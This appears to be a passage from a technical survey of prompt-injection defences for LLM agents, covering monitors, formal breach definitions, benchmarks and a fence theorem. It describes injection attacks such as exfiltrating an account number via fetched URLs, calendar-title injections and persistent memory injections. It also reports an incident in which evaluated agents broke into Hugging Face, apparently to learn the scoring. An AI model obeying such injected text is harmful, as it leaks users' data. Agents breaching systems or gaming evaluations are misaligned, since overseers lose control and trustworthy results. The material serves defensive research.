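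Those experiments used ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks. In nearly all of them, the agent takes part of its plan from the text that carries the attack. Across four models, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded in 12.9% to 68.1% of runs. Against *Trident*, 3.4% to 4.8% succeeded when the testers granted every approval request. None succeeded when the testers assumed that the user rejected every request showing the attacker's action.

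The defended agent completed 54.2% to 74.2% of attacked runs and asked for approval about once per run. Even without an attack, it completed fewer tasks than the undefended agent (60% against 80% in one set of runs with GPT-4.1). A run cost $0.10 to $0.24, compared with at most about $0.05 without the defence.

The guarantees depend on the trusted sources and the root policy being sound. In one example, the rules allow a payment of up to $5,000 to the account in a vendor's record. If an attacker could edit that record, the monitor would allow a payment to the attacker's account. On AgentDojo, one of 909 attacks against one of the models succeeded despite user review. The injected text asked the agent to visit a web page, which the root policy allowed without approval.

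Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, take a position between these two. They assume that the attacker fully controls the agent's model, but they trust a second model to write the rules, because it sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation. Its rules excluded 93% to 95% of AgentDojo attacks and 62% to 85% of attacks on a benchmark with longer tasks. The agent's success rate stayed within a few percent of an unrestricted agent's. But if the second model misunderstands the request, the monitor enforces the wrong rules. The model that writes rules in *Trident* can make the same mistake, but the root policy limits the damage.

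### An agent under the attacker's control

Baig and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses every tool call and its arguments. Their security goal, scope confinement, must hold anyway:

Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(t), with the union over all t in E(p).

Here p is the user, E(p) is the set of customers whose data p may see, and σ is any sequence of tool calls. Whatever tool calls the agent makes, every row it receives must belong to a customer in E(p).

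The argument for this has three steps. No tool call can widen the set of customers, the set comes from a signed credential that the attacker can't forge, and every database query filters by that set. None of these steps depends on the language model's behaviour. Baig and colleagues describe this as a conditional argument, not a machine-checked proof.

The filter's protection depends on four assumptions. All data must pass through the filter, the credential must list the right customers, nothing may alter the list during a connection, and one user's connection must never serve another user. If the last assumption failed, one user could receive another's data without any faulty query or any sign in the log.

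Scope confinement also permits reads of any data the user is entitled to see, even data outside the current task. In the experiment, the user was entitled to see three hotels' data but was working on only one, so the reads that the ordinary permission check allowed were within E(p) and did not violate scope confinement. To block such reads, Baig and colleagues removed the choice of hotel from the tool. The production system uses signed credentials instead of the setting that some agents rewrote, and it refused all seven kinds of missing or invalid credentials they tried.

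Removing the choice also blocks legitimate requests. A manager can't use the restricted tool to compare two of her own hotels. The production system was also slow. Opening a new connection for each request took 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query, and queries for a user with 15 customers took about 10 seconds. Baig and colleagues attribute most of the slow queries to a missing database index, and the connection time includes a private network link, so other deployments may be faster.

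### Harm within the rules

A guarantee that assumes the model is totally compromised still holds when the model is replaced. Baig and colleagues gave agents a fake system directive to read another hotel's data, using a version of the tool that still let agents name a hotel. Agents using an older GPT model or Gemini each obeyed in all 18 trials, while agents using Claude or one of three newer GPT models never did. A developer who relied on the model to refuse could lose that protection by switching models. Aljumaily and colleagues found that two small open-weight models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, but only 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks succeeded under the strictest monitor.

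But a guarantee of this kind covers only what code outside the model can enforce, and an agent can do many kinds of harm through actions it is allowed to take. Alice asked for a summary, so the attacker's email could make the assistant tell her that her bank wants her to ring a certain number, and the monitor would have no forbidden tool call to block. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), another defence that checks tool calls, explicitly excludes false summaries and phishing links in the agent's replies. *Trident* does not stop misleading summaries either.

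Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised model behind their strictest monitor. The attacker still succeeded in 23.1% of episodes, through permitted actions such as writing a false report. None of these actions counted as severe, and the average harm was only 0.69 out of 10. But the scale scores every file write as 3, however damaging its contents, and 23.1% of 3 is 0.69. The low average is therefore weak evidence of how much harm a false report could do.

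Harm can also come from a series of permitted actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads confidential material and later sends a message outside the company. Either action may be acceptable alone. A monitor that records earlier calls can block the combination, but only if someone has written a rule for it. Checking that a policy captures what the user wanted is still an open research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

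The model should stay outside the trusted base despite these objections. They do mean that developers should say which harms the monitor leaves the model to prevent, because the model's resistance to manipulation still matters for those harms. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, adding prompt-based defences to the strictest monitor cut the success rate of single attacks from about 4% to 0.3%. The defences made no difference when the model was fully compromised, and they reduced completion of harmless tasks by 4.5%.

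An agent may also misbehave without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

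A filter for hostile incoming text, such as CAITLYN, offers little protection in such a case. Scope confinement and the root policy in *Trident* still apply, because neither depends on why the agent makes a call. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) names the model itself as the main adversary. All three designs assume that the agent cannot get around the code that enforces the rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the agents in the OpenAI incident bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure. The trusted base therefore has to withstand attacks by the agent itself.

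## How a security breach is defined

The email assistant's adversary model describes a breach as an email or web request that reveals something about Alice's account number. This description is too loose for a proof or a test. For example, it leaves unclear whether the attacker has learned something when an expected email doesn't arrive. Researchers have proposed several exact conditions, but these differ on whether even some ordinary behaviour counts as a breach.

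### Noninterference

Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982, requires that what an observer sees does not depend on the secrets. Dongol compares pairs of runs. For a run r, let Act(r) be everything the attacker sends and Obs(r) everything the attacker sees. Two runs that differ in their secrets leak if

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

An agent satisfies noninterference if no two of its runs leak.

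Applying this condition to Alice's assistant means comparing two runs with the same email but different account numbers, 1111 and 2222. If the language model follows the injected instruction, the attacker's server gets a request ending in 1111 in one run and 2222 in the other, which counts as a leak. The condition also covers a runtime that blocks messages containing the account number. A guess of "1111" then reaches the attacker only in the run where the account number is 2222. The leak isn't visible in either run alone, because the message that arrives contains only the attacker's own guess.

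Noninterference is a reasonable requirement for Alice's summary, since the task sends nothing to anyone, but it is too strict for many other tasks. Dongol's example is a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with its user's availability. If Alice is free on Tuesday in one run and on Thursday in the other, the same request gets two different replies. This counts as a leak under noninterference, even though the assistant did what Alice wanted.

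A language model samples its actions at random, so two runs can differ even when the secrets are the same. The definition therefore has to compare probabilities. *PACE* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, describes a version in which no observer can tell the two cases apart by more than a tolerance δ. It uses this version only as a standard for comparison and does not claim to meet it.

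Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove a probabilistic version for every agent written in a small programming language they designed. Their theorem does not cover what an attacker could learn from whether a program finishes. They also show how easily CaMeL, a defence that labels data by origin, can miss a leak. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a program changes it based on secret data. Suppose a flag starts as "rich" and the program clears it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program never changes the flag, so the flag stays unmarked and the program can send an email that reveals the balance is high.

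On the banking tasks in AgentDojo, Garby and colleagues' agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with policy checks off. Turning the checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate.

Noninterference can also apply in the other direction, to stop the attacker's text from affecting what the agent does. *Trident* gives this kind of guarantee when both of its budgets are zero.

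### Declassification

Declassification weakens noninterference by permitting specified releases. Let R(r) be the part of a run's secrets that a release policy lets the attacker learn. In one version, delimited release, the attacker's view has to be the same only when the permitted parts are the same:

if Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and R(r₁) = R(r₂), then Obs(r₁) = Obs(r₂).

For the calendar assistant, R could be the hours when Alice is free. The reply may then depend on those hours but not on why she is busy. The assistant must give the same reply whether her Monday morning appointment is a hospital visit or a haircut.

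Policies can also restrict who may release something, where and when. *Agent libOS* permits single-use releases, each tied to one exact message and recipient.

The drawback is that someone has to write a policy for each task. A policy for meeting requests doesn't cover Alice asking the assistant to claim a refund. Dongol adds that a release policy describes what may leave the system, not what an injection has added. If the policy allows the calendar to be released, it does so whether a meeting request or an injected command prompted the reply. A stricter version, robust declassification, forbids the attacker to influence what the agent releases. But a stranger's meeting request also influences what the agent releases, so this version rejects the calendar assistant too, unless its designers explicitly endorse the test for a genuine request.

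Some designs let a language model judge whether an output is a breach. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives a separate model the protected records and the proposed output, and asks whether the output is safe to release. *GIF* (2026) first estimates which parts of the context influenced the output. It then asks a model whether that influence was harmful, because the user's request may require private information. This avoids writing a policy by hand, but the definition of a breach then depends on the model's judgment.

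### Contextual security

Noninterference for secrets does not cover an email that makes the assistant delete Alice's files, because the attacker may learn nothing from the deletion. Siu and colleagues ask instead whether each action is legitimate in its context, which they write as

C = (p, T, M, E, S, G).

As before, p is the user's request, T is the record of earlier actions and results, and M is the memory. E is the state of outside systems such as the file store. S is the set of authenticated sources, such as a logged-in user. G is a permission graph that records which sources may access or influence which others.

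Checking an action a also requires facts that the context does not directly contain. Five oracle functions supply these facts. An oracle is an idealised function that always gives the right answer, even if no one knows how to compute it.

- H_p(p) returns the objective o of the user's request.
- H_T(T, o) is 1 if the record so far serves that objective, and 0 otherwise.
- H_a(a, T, o) is 1 if the proposed action serves it, and 0 otherwise.
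- I returns the inputs that acted as instructions for the action.
- L traces an input to its sources.

An action is secure if it meets all four of these conditions:

- Task alignment: o is an objective the agent may pursue, and H_T(T, o) = 1.
- Action alignment: H_a(a, T, o) = 1.
- Source authorization: every source of the instructions that I returns is in S, or H_a(a, T, o) = 1.
- Data isolation: G permits data to flow from each source of the tool call's arguments to each of the call's destinations.

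Siu and colleagues illustrate this with a command to delete the file with ID 13. Suppose Alice's assistant can delete files and proposes this call in two situations.

| | Authorised | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | Delete file 13, an old draft | Summarise an email |
| Source of the instruction to delete | Alice | The stranger who wrote the email |
| Task alignment | Holds | Holds, since the assistant has so far only read the email |
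| Action alignment | Holds | Fails |
| Source authorization | Holds | Fails |
| Data isolation | Holds | Fails if G bars strangers from influencing the file store |
| Verdict | Secure | Breach |

A filter that looks only at the command sees the same text both times. It must either block Alice's clean-up or allow the attack.

The definition is flawed, however, because the source authorization condition never changes the verdict. Source authorization makes an exception for actions that serve the user's request, so that a user can tell an agent to follow a recipe from an unauthenticated website. But action alignment already requires every action to serve the request, so any action that meets it also meets source authorization.

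This contradicts one of Siu and colleagues' own examples, in which a cooking assistant is ordering ingredients and the recipe page contains an instruction to use a particular payment card. They call paying with that card a violation, even though the purchase serves the user's request. The formula classifies it as secure. Removing the exception would make the payment a violation, but it would also prohibit the agent from following the recipe. A corrected formula would have to distinguish choices the user has left to the recipe from choices the user has not, such as which payment card to use.

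Siu and colleagues acknowledge that checking one action at a time can miss harm from a series of permitted actions. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) cites a proof by Pandey and colleagues that authorising each action separately does not guarantee that the whole is authorised. Siu and colleagues derived their four properties from attacks in 87 papers and do not claim that the list is complete. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses the same four properties.

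### When the oracles are approximate

Nobody can compute these oracles exactly. Finding which inputs acted as instructions is an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Tracing sources requires following information through a neural network. A language model can judge whether an action serves a request, but its answers may be inconsistent, especially when an attacker wrote part of its input.

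Siu and colleagues cite AgentDojo results as evidence that approximating H_a helps most. An injection detector cut successful attacks by 86% and a filter on the agent's tools cut them by 88%, while marking outside text or repeating the user's request cut them by at most 28%. This is weak evidence because an injection detector looks for suspicious text and does not judge whether an action serves the request. Elsewhere, Siu and colleagues class such detectors as checks on source authorization. The detector also reduced the completion of harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

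If the oracles are imperfect, an action that passes the checks may still be a breach. Siu and colleagues leave open how accurate the approximations need to be. A low average error rate would not be enough, because an attacker can search for the inputs on which a judge fails. A runtime can still check parts of the definition exactly, because the authenticated sources and the permission graph can be ordinary records. Test designers can also decide in advance who is authorised to do what, so they know the right verdict without an oracle.

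*SudoBench* (2026) tests how well ten models judge authorization. On injection cases where the right answer depends on who wrote the text, the average score rose from 6.2% to 49.6% when the context named the source. On confused-deputy cases, stating the session's permissions raised the average from 4.9% to 51.8%. Missing context therefore explains many of the errors, but the models still failed about half the time when they had the relevant fact. Six of the ten models did worse on those injection cases with the full context than with the source alone.

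### Security games

Cryptographers often define a breach through a game. A challenger runs the system, an attacker interacts with it under set rules, and a fixed condition determines whether the attacker has won. The system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power wins much more often than a stated baseline.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a security game for AI systems in general. It assumes a function φ(prompt, context, result) that accepts a result if it is correct, useful and harmless. A system is p-complete if, whenever an efficient program chooses the prompt and context without seeing the model, φ accepts the system's result with probability at least p.

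1. The challenger collects data and trains the model over one or more rounds. If the rules allow it, the attacker replaces some or all of the data.
2. The attacker receives a copy of the trained model, permission to query it, or neither, depending on the rules.
3. The attacker chooses the user's prompt and the context. If the rules do not allow the attacker to inject context, the challenger empties it.
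4. The challenger runs the model. The attacker wins if φ rejects the result and the win is not trivial.

The attacker's advantage is

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p),

and the system is secure to level ε if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε. The formula subtracts 1 − p because the system sometimes fails without an attack. If p is 0.95 and an attacker wins 30% of the time, the advantage is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

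Some wins show nothing about security. An attacker who controls all the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly, then win by asking whether they can. A second function, ψ, takes the record of the game as input and cancels such wins. Villa and colleagues say which parts of the record ψ should use but don't give a general rule for ψ. If the attacker can't change the training data, ψ never cancels a win.

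A low advantage is reassuring only if p is high. Completeness covers every efficient way of choosing the prompt and context, including writing a hostile email, so an attacker who can only write such emails, with no access to the model or its training data, has no advantage by definition. If hostile emails fool an assistant 90% of the time, p can be at most 0.1, and the formula subtracts the damage as part of the baseline. The game also lets the attacker choose the user's prompt, so applying it to Alice's case would require holding her request fixed.

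Games can also show that two goals conflict. Villa and colleagues consider a strict form of confidentiality for training data. The attacker supplies all but one of n training examples and two candidates for the last. The challenger adds one candidate to the other examples and trains on them, and the attacker guesses which candidate was used. The data is confidential if the attacker is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε.

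Now suppose the examples are pictures labelled "cat" or "dog", and swap the labels one picture at a time. Confidentiality means that each swap can change the probability of any given answer by at most 2ε. After n swaps, every label is the wrong way round, and a system that learns from its data should give the opposite answers. But the total change is at most 2nε. If the system learns equally well whichever label means which animal, its completeness satisfies

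p ≤ 1/2 + nε.

With 1,000 pictures and ε = 0.0001, p is at most 0.6, little better than tossing a coin. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 1.5, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The conflict is therefore serious only when ε is very small compared with 1/n, as cryptographers usually require. The conflict also concerns only training data. Keeping Alice's account number out of a web request does not conflict with completeness in this way, and Villa and colleagues would make it part of φ.

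They also show that when one model proposes results and a second filters them, and the two are complete with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the combination is complete with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. If each model is complete with probability 0.95, the combination is only guaranteed to be complete with probability 0.90.

### AgentSecBench

No program can compute φ, so an experiment needs a winning condition that a program can check. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, combine a game with a form of noninterference. Let O be text from an attacker and O₀ harmless text containing the same permitted information. For a forbidden event Bad, they require

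|Pr[Bad | O] − Pr[Bad | O₀]| ≤ ε.

They test this with three games, in which Bad occurs when an exact marker appears in the model's output. In the first, the model is given a document to summarise that ends with an instruction to print the marker. In the second, the user asks about one customer, and the context also contains another customer's record with a secret marker. In the third, a tool result contains an instruction to use a forbidden tool. The measured advantage is the rate of Bad with the attack minus the rate without it.

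Alpay and Alpay ran eight tasks per game on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with six defence settings. Each attack had a harmless counterpart, for a total of 576 runs. No marker appeared in a harmless run, so the advantage equals the attack success rate. They also recorded how often each defence removed the marker or forbidden tool name before the model could read it.

| Defence | Injected instruction | Other customer's secret | Forbidden tool | Average advantage | Removed before reading |
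|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.8% | 93.8% | 0.375 | 0% |
| Delimiters around outside text | 6.2% | 56.2% | 68.8% | 0.438 | 0% |
| Filtering records by customer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.333 | 33.3% |
| Restricting tools | 0% | 18.8% | 0% | 0.062 | 33.3% |
| Filtering suspicious lines | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.042 | 54.2% |
| Combined | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.000 | 100% |

Delimiters seem to make attacks slightly more likely to succeed overall. Each defence faced only 48 attacks, of which 21 succeeded with delimiters and 18 with no defence. Delimiters tripled the leaks of the other customer's secret but reduced the use of the forbidden tool. The first game is almost uninformative because the undefended models never printed the marker.

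The zeros for the combined defence are close to guaranteed, since a model that never reads a random marker could output it only by guessing. Real secrets are harder to remove because they don't come with known markers. Finding an exact marker in the output proves a breach, but the test misses secrets that are paraphrased or encoded. If the assistant sent Alice's account number backwards, for example, the test would record no leak.

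These results are weak evidence about current agents, which use much larger models. The harmless tasks are also an undemanding comparison, since even the undefended models averaged only 0.361 out of 1 on a word-matching score.

### Three cases under five definitions

Three cases from Dongol show where the definitions disagree. In each, a stranger's email contains an injection that succeeds.

In the first case, Alice has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An email that doesn't request one says "send your calendar", and the assistant does. In the second, the assistant also has a private reset code, and the injection makes it send that too. In the third, a model without tools reads the email and Alice's private notes, and the assistant replies 1 or 0 depending on that model's answer. The injection makes the answer depend on the notes, so the reply reveals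 one bit about them.

Dongol gives the verdicts in the first two rows below. The others come from applying each definition to the cases.

| Definition | Calendar | Reset code | One-bit reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Delimited release, with a policy for the task | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Siu and colleagues | Breach | Breach | Depends on how L traces sources |
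| Villa and colleagues | Breach if φ requires a genuine meeting request | Breach | Breach only when the reply is wrong |
| Alpay and Alpay | No breach | Breach if the code appears unaltered | No breach |

The verdict in the calendar case depends on whether a breach means that the attacker learned something forbidden or that the assistant obeyed a stranger. The stranger could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting, so sharing it does not violate the release policy. Siu and colleagues still count the action as a breach because it does not serve Alice's instruction to answer meeting requests.

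The one-bit reply is hard to judge because the message is just a 1 or a 0. If L traces only copied data, the digit comes from the assistant's own program, and data isolation holds. If L also traces what influenced the choice of digit, the notes count as a source and data isolation fails. Villa and colleagues' φ examines a single result, so it can reject a wrong answer but cannot detect that different notes would have changed the answer.

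Dongol's own definition, relative security, compares the agent with a copy whose model never follows injected instructions. Under this definition, the calendar reply is not a breach, because a genuine request would make the copy reveal the same information, but the other two are. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* makes a similar comparison for injected actions, such as an extra payment to the attacker.

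## A machine-checked model of agents that plan before they read

Relative security compares an agent with a copy that ignores injected instructions, so it applies only when we know what that copy would do. Dongol's framework, PlanTERS (Plan-Then-Execute Relative Security), therefore covers only agents that decide on their tool calls before reading anything an attacker could have written.

### Plan, model and monitor

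*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this design plan-then-execute. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The assistant writes a plan with two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss, then carries it out. An injection hidden in a calendar entry can't add another call, but it can change the text of the email.

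In PlanTERS, a trusted planner turns the user's request into a list of commands. A command can read trusted input, read untrusted content, call a tool, compute a value, jump to another command or start a new session. Jumps let a plan respond differently to different emails, but only in ways the planner wrote in advance. The language model does the steps that need it, such as summarising an email. The runtime monitor decides whether to allow every read of untrusted content and every tool call.

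Two agents run the same plan under the same monitor. The LLM agent represents the deployed system, and its model may obey instructions in the text it reads. The reference agent's model treats untrusted text only as data. *Relative Security* (Derrick, Dongol and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of comparison for the Spectre and Meltdown vulnerabilities. Modern processors run some instructions early, based on a guess about what the program will do next, which can reveal secrets that running the program in order would not.

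### How the attacker controls the model

The attacker writes the untrusted content but cannot change the plan, the monitor or the trusted inputs. The rest of the threat model has three axes:

- Observation is what the attacker sees. This may be only the messages that arrive, or also when each step happens, or also which requests the monitor refuses.
- Control of the model is how the attacker makes the model depart from the plan.
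- Injection is what an obeyed instruction does. It may make one tool call, run a whole program or corrupt an answer that the plan uses.

The attacker controls the model by choosing two functions, a parser and an oracle. The parser determines what the model treats as an instruction. For a text v,

parse(v) = (t, g) or ⊥.

Here t is the tool to call, g computes the call's arguments from the agent's memory, and ⊥ means the model finds no instruction in v. Before each step, the oracle picks one of the untrusted texts in the model's context, or none. If the text it picks contains an instruction, the LLM agent makes the call specified there instead of taking the plan's next step.

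The arguments can include any secret in memory, but the oracle's choices depend only on how many steps the agent has taken. A model that samples at random also fits this description, as long as its choices don't depend on the secrets or the monitor's answers. The attacker could have chosen any outcome of that sampling, so a proof for every parser and oracle covers them all.

The single-call version, however, cannot represent an email that says "fetch my page only if the account number starts with 1", because whether the model makes the call would depend on a secret. The version with whole programs can represent it, since a program can test the number before making the call.

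### Four agents and their references

Leaky Summariser is the formal version of Alice's email assistant. Its plan has three commands, and the agent may use two tools, Inbox and Fetch. The parser turns the attacker's email into a call to Fetch with the account number attached, and the oracle makes the model follow the email's instructions as soon as it has read them.

| Step | Reference agent | LLM agent |
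|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads the account number | Reads the account number |
| 1 | Reads the email | Reads the email |
| 2 | Writes the summary | Fetches the attacker's page, with the account number in the address |
| 3 | Finished | Writes the summary |

The injected call only postpones the plan, so Alice still gets her summary and may notice nothing.

To state relative security, let Sec(r) be the secrets that the agent reads in a run r. As before, Act(r) is what the attacker sends and Obs(r) is what the attacker sees. The LLM agent is relatively secure if, for any two of its runs with

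Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂),

the reference agent has two runs with

Act(v₁) = Act(v₂), Obs(v₁) ≠ Obs(v₂), Sec(v₁) = Sec(r₁) and Sec(v₂) = Sec(r₂).

Each reference run must also start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the run it matches. In plain terms, if an injection lets the attacker distinguish two values of the user's data, some input must also let the attacker distinguish them through the reference.

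Leaky Summariser fails. Two account numbers produce two different web requests, but the reference sends nothing whatever the email contains.

Fenced Summariser has the same plan and a stricter monitor. The monitor keeps a set C of tools and allows a call only if its tool is in C. Whenever the agent reads untrusted content, the monitor removes a fixed set R of tools from C, which is called a fence. With R = {Fetch}, Fetch is no longer in C when the model tries to use it. The monitor therefore denies the call, the attacker sees nothing, and the agent is relatively secure.

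Meeting Reply is the calendar assistant that obeys an email saying only "send your calendar". The reference would ignore this email. But the definition requires the two reference runs only to use the same email as each other, which need not be the attacker's. Both can use a genuine meeting request, so Meeting Reply passes. This result applies only to that one injection.

In Reset Code, the injection also asks for a private reset code. When two runs have the same calendar but different codes, the agent sends the attacker different messages. No email makes the reference send the code, so the agent fails.

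### Where to put the fence

A plan can also raise the fence itself by calling Lock. The monitor then denies every Send call for the rest of the run. Three agents call Lock, at different points.

| Agent | Position of the lock | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | After reading the email and then a secret | The injection can send the secret before the lock |
| Middle Fence | After reading the email but before reading the secret | The injection can send data already in memory |
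| Early Fence | Before reading the email | Secure for every parser and oracle, if each injection is a single call |

Middle Fence may still leak private data even though the lock comes before the agent reads the secret, because the agent's memory may hold such data from an earlier session. The comparison with processors is misleading here because a barrier against Spectre can go just before the code that would leak. An injection adds its own leaking call, which the model can make at any time after reading the email.

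### The fence theorem

The fence theorem generalises Fenced Summariser to every plan. Suppose the monitor revokes the tools in R whenever the agent reads untrusted content. The LLM agent is relatively secure under these conditions:

- Each injection is a single call to a tool in R.
- No trusted input gives back a tool in R.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.
- The attacker sees only the contents and order of the messages that arrive, and the proof compares only runs in which equally many arrive between reads.
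- The run ends.

Within these limits, the theorem holds for every plan, parser and oracle.

The proof follows a run of the LLM agent and builds a run of the reference beside it, with the same secrets and the same emails. It relies on one fact that stays true throughout:

if the model's context contains untrusted text, then C ∩ R = ∅.

The context is empty at the start, so there is nothing to check. Reading an email adds untrusted text to the context, but the monitor removes the tools in R from C at the same moment, and nothing puts them back. When the LLM agent takes a step of the plan, the reference takes the same step and gets the same answer from the monitor.

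When the LLM agent makes an injected call, the instruction must already be in its context, so the monitor denies the call. The denial doesn't change the plan's position or the monitor's state, and the attacker doesn't see it, so the reference can wait. The two runs therefore end with the same secrets, attacker inputs and observations, and any leak in the LLM agent is also a leak in the reference.

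The theorem's usefulness depends on R being complete, but a large R can stop the agent from doing its job. Dongol models a reported attack on an agent connected to GitHub, in which a stranger's issue on a public repository made the agent publish private data in a pull request. Revoking the agent's ability to open pull requests once it has read an issue blocks the attack. It could also block the user's task, because the user had asked the agent to deal with the open issues, which may require a pull request.

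An assistant that handles one email after another also needs its tools restored. In the Stale Loop example, each day's report from the user restores Send while an earlier email is still in the context, and the model can then obey that email. A session fence prevents this by restoring the tools only when a new session clears the context. Because the assistant's loop never ends, the proof also has to assume that the model doesn't obey injected instructions forever. Otherwise the injected calls could stall the plan, and no completed run of the reference would read the same sequence of secrets.

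The guarantee also depends on the restriction to single calls. In Poisoned Variable, the plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the email's text back to its sender. The injected program makes no calls, but it overwrites the stored email with the secret, which the plan's own Send call then delivers to the sender. Revoking Send would stop the planned reply. A sandbox that discards the program's changes to memory restores the guarantee, provided the fence covers injected reads as well as calls.

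Corrupting data also works in practice. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes 108 attacks that imitate the markers between data fields, so that the model misreads trusted values. Of these, 49.1% succeeded against an agent using GPT-5.2 with no added defence, and 25.0% succeeded when a separate model without tools handled the untrusted text.

### Messages, timing and refusals

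PlanTERS defines three kinds of attacker by what they see. An event-level attacker sees the contents and order of the messages and web requests that arrive. A step-level attacker also sees when each step happens. An attacker with views can also see refusals or which sources the agent reads.

Two approval schemes show why the difference matters. In both, the agent reads an email from the attacker, Alice approves a reply, and the plan sends the reply. In the email, the attacker asks for private data that is in the agent's memory but that the plan never sends.

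In Tool Approval, Alice's approval permits the next Send call, whatever it contains. If the model obeys an injected instruction after she approves and before the plan sends her reply, the attacker receives the private data. The injected call also uses up the approval, so the monitor then denies Alice's own reply. Both event-level and step-level attackers learn the secret.

In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact text, so an injected call gets through only if the private data happens to match it. If she approves the reply "Tuesday", for example, the private data must also be "Tuesday".

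| | Private data is "Friday" | Private data is "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| Injected call | Denied | Allowed |
| Planned reply | Allowed | Denied, because the injected call used the approval |
| What arrives | "Tuesday" | "Tuesday" |
| When it arrives | At the planned step | One step early |

An event-level attacker sees the same thing in both cases, so the agent is secure at that level. A step-level attacker learns whether the private data is "Tuesday", which the reference never reveals. PlanTERS counts steps rather than seconds, so it doesn't show whether anyone could detect this difference despite the ordinary delays of email.

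The event level also misses some leaks, because it compares two runs only if the same number of messages reaches the attacker between consecutive reads. For example, an attacker can learn Alice's account number by seeing which emailed guess the runtime blocks. The event level misses this leak because one run delivers a message that the other does not, so it does not compare them.

The step level can catch this, but it misses other leaks because it compares only runs with the same number of steps. Agents covered by the fence theorem don't have this problem, because each run sends exactly the same messages as its matching reference run.

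### Seven assumptions about the deployment

The theorems apply to a real agent only if its runtime satisfies seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the model cannot skip or change a step | The model writes the planned email itself and changes the recipient |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor | The agent has a browser that bypasses the monitor |
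| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor allows the read | The runtime loads new mail before asking the monitor |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see | The attacker receives an error message |
| Limited observation | The attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the effects of internal steps, such as showing Alice a reply | Displaying the reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
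| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted text | Long-term memory carries an instruction into the next session |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to the sources of trusted input | The calendar accepts invitations from strangers |

Researchers have broken several of these assumptions in widely used products. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked private data through an automatically loaded image, without the user clicking anything. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), the attacker put an instruction in the title of a Google Calendar invitation, and it took effect when the victim asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events. A plan that treated the calendar as trusted input would have read the title without triggering a fence.

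Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* shows that an injection can persist across sessions. Untrusted text made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory, and ChatGPT leaked whatever the user typed in later conversations. OpenAI released a fix, but SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reports that the security firm Radware also planted an instruction in that memory.

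In Dongol's model of the original attack, the failure occurs when the new session restores the image tool and the runtime then loads the stored instruction without revoking the tool. If the monitor treats loading memory as an untrusted read, the theorem applies again.

### The verdicts and the proof

Dongol judges 25 small agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the other six depend on a further condition.

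| Agent | Secure if | Leaks if |
|---|---|---|
| Call Approval | The attacker sees only messages | The attacker also sees timing |
| Tagged Dual LLM | Refused requests stay hidden | The attacker sees what a refused request contained |
| Permission Probe | Refusals stay hidden | The attacker sees which tool the monitor refused |
| Poisoned Variable | A sandbox discards the injected program's changes | The changes persist |
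| Conditional Fetch | The attacker cannot see which page the agent reads | The attacker runs the server that hosts the pages |
| Spotlit Summariser | The model ignores instructions in text marked as untrusted | The model obeys them anyway |

These agents are test cases for the definitions, so the proportions don't measure how many real agents are secure. Six of the ten secure verdicts hold only for the injections modelled. Allow-List, for example, can fetch only a newsletter's address. It withstands one email that asks for the newsletter and another that asks for the attacker's page. But an email that asks for the newsletter if a secret is 0, and the attacker's page otherwise, reveals the secret to a step-level attacker.

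A small change in the order of steps can also reverse a verdict. Budget First may send only one message, and its plan sends that message before reading any email, so an injected Send call always fails. Budget Race has the same limit but reads the email first, so an injected call can send a reset code as the one permitted message.

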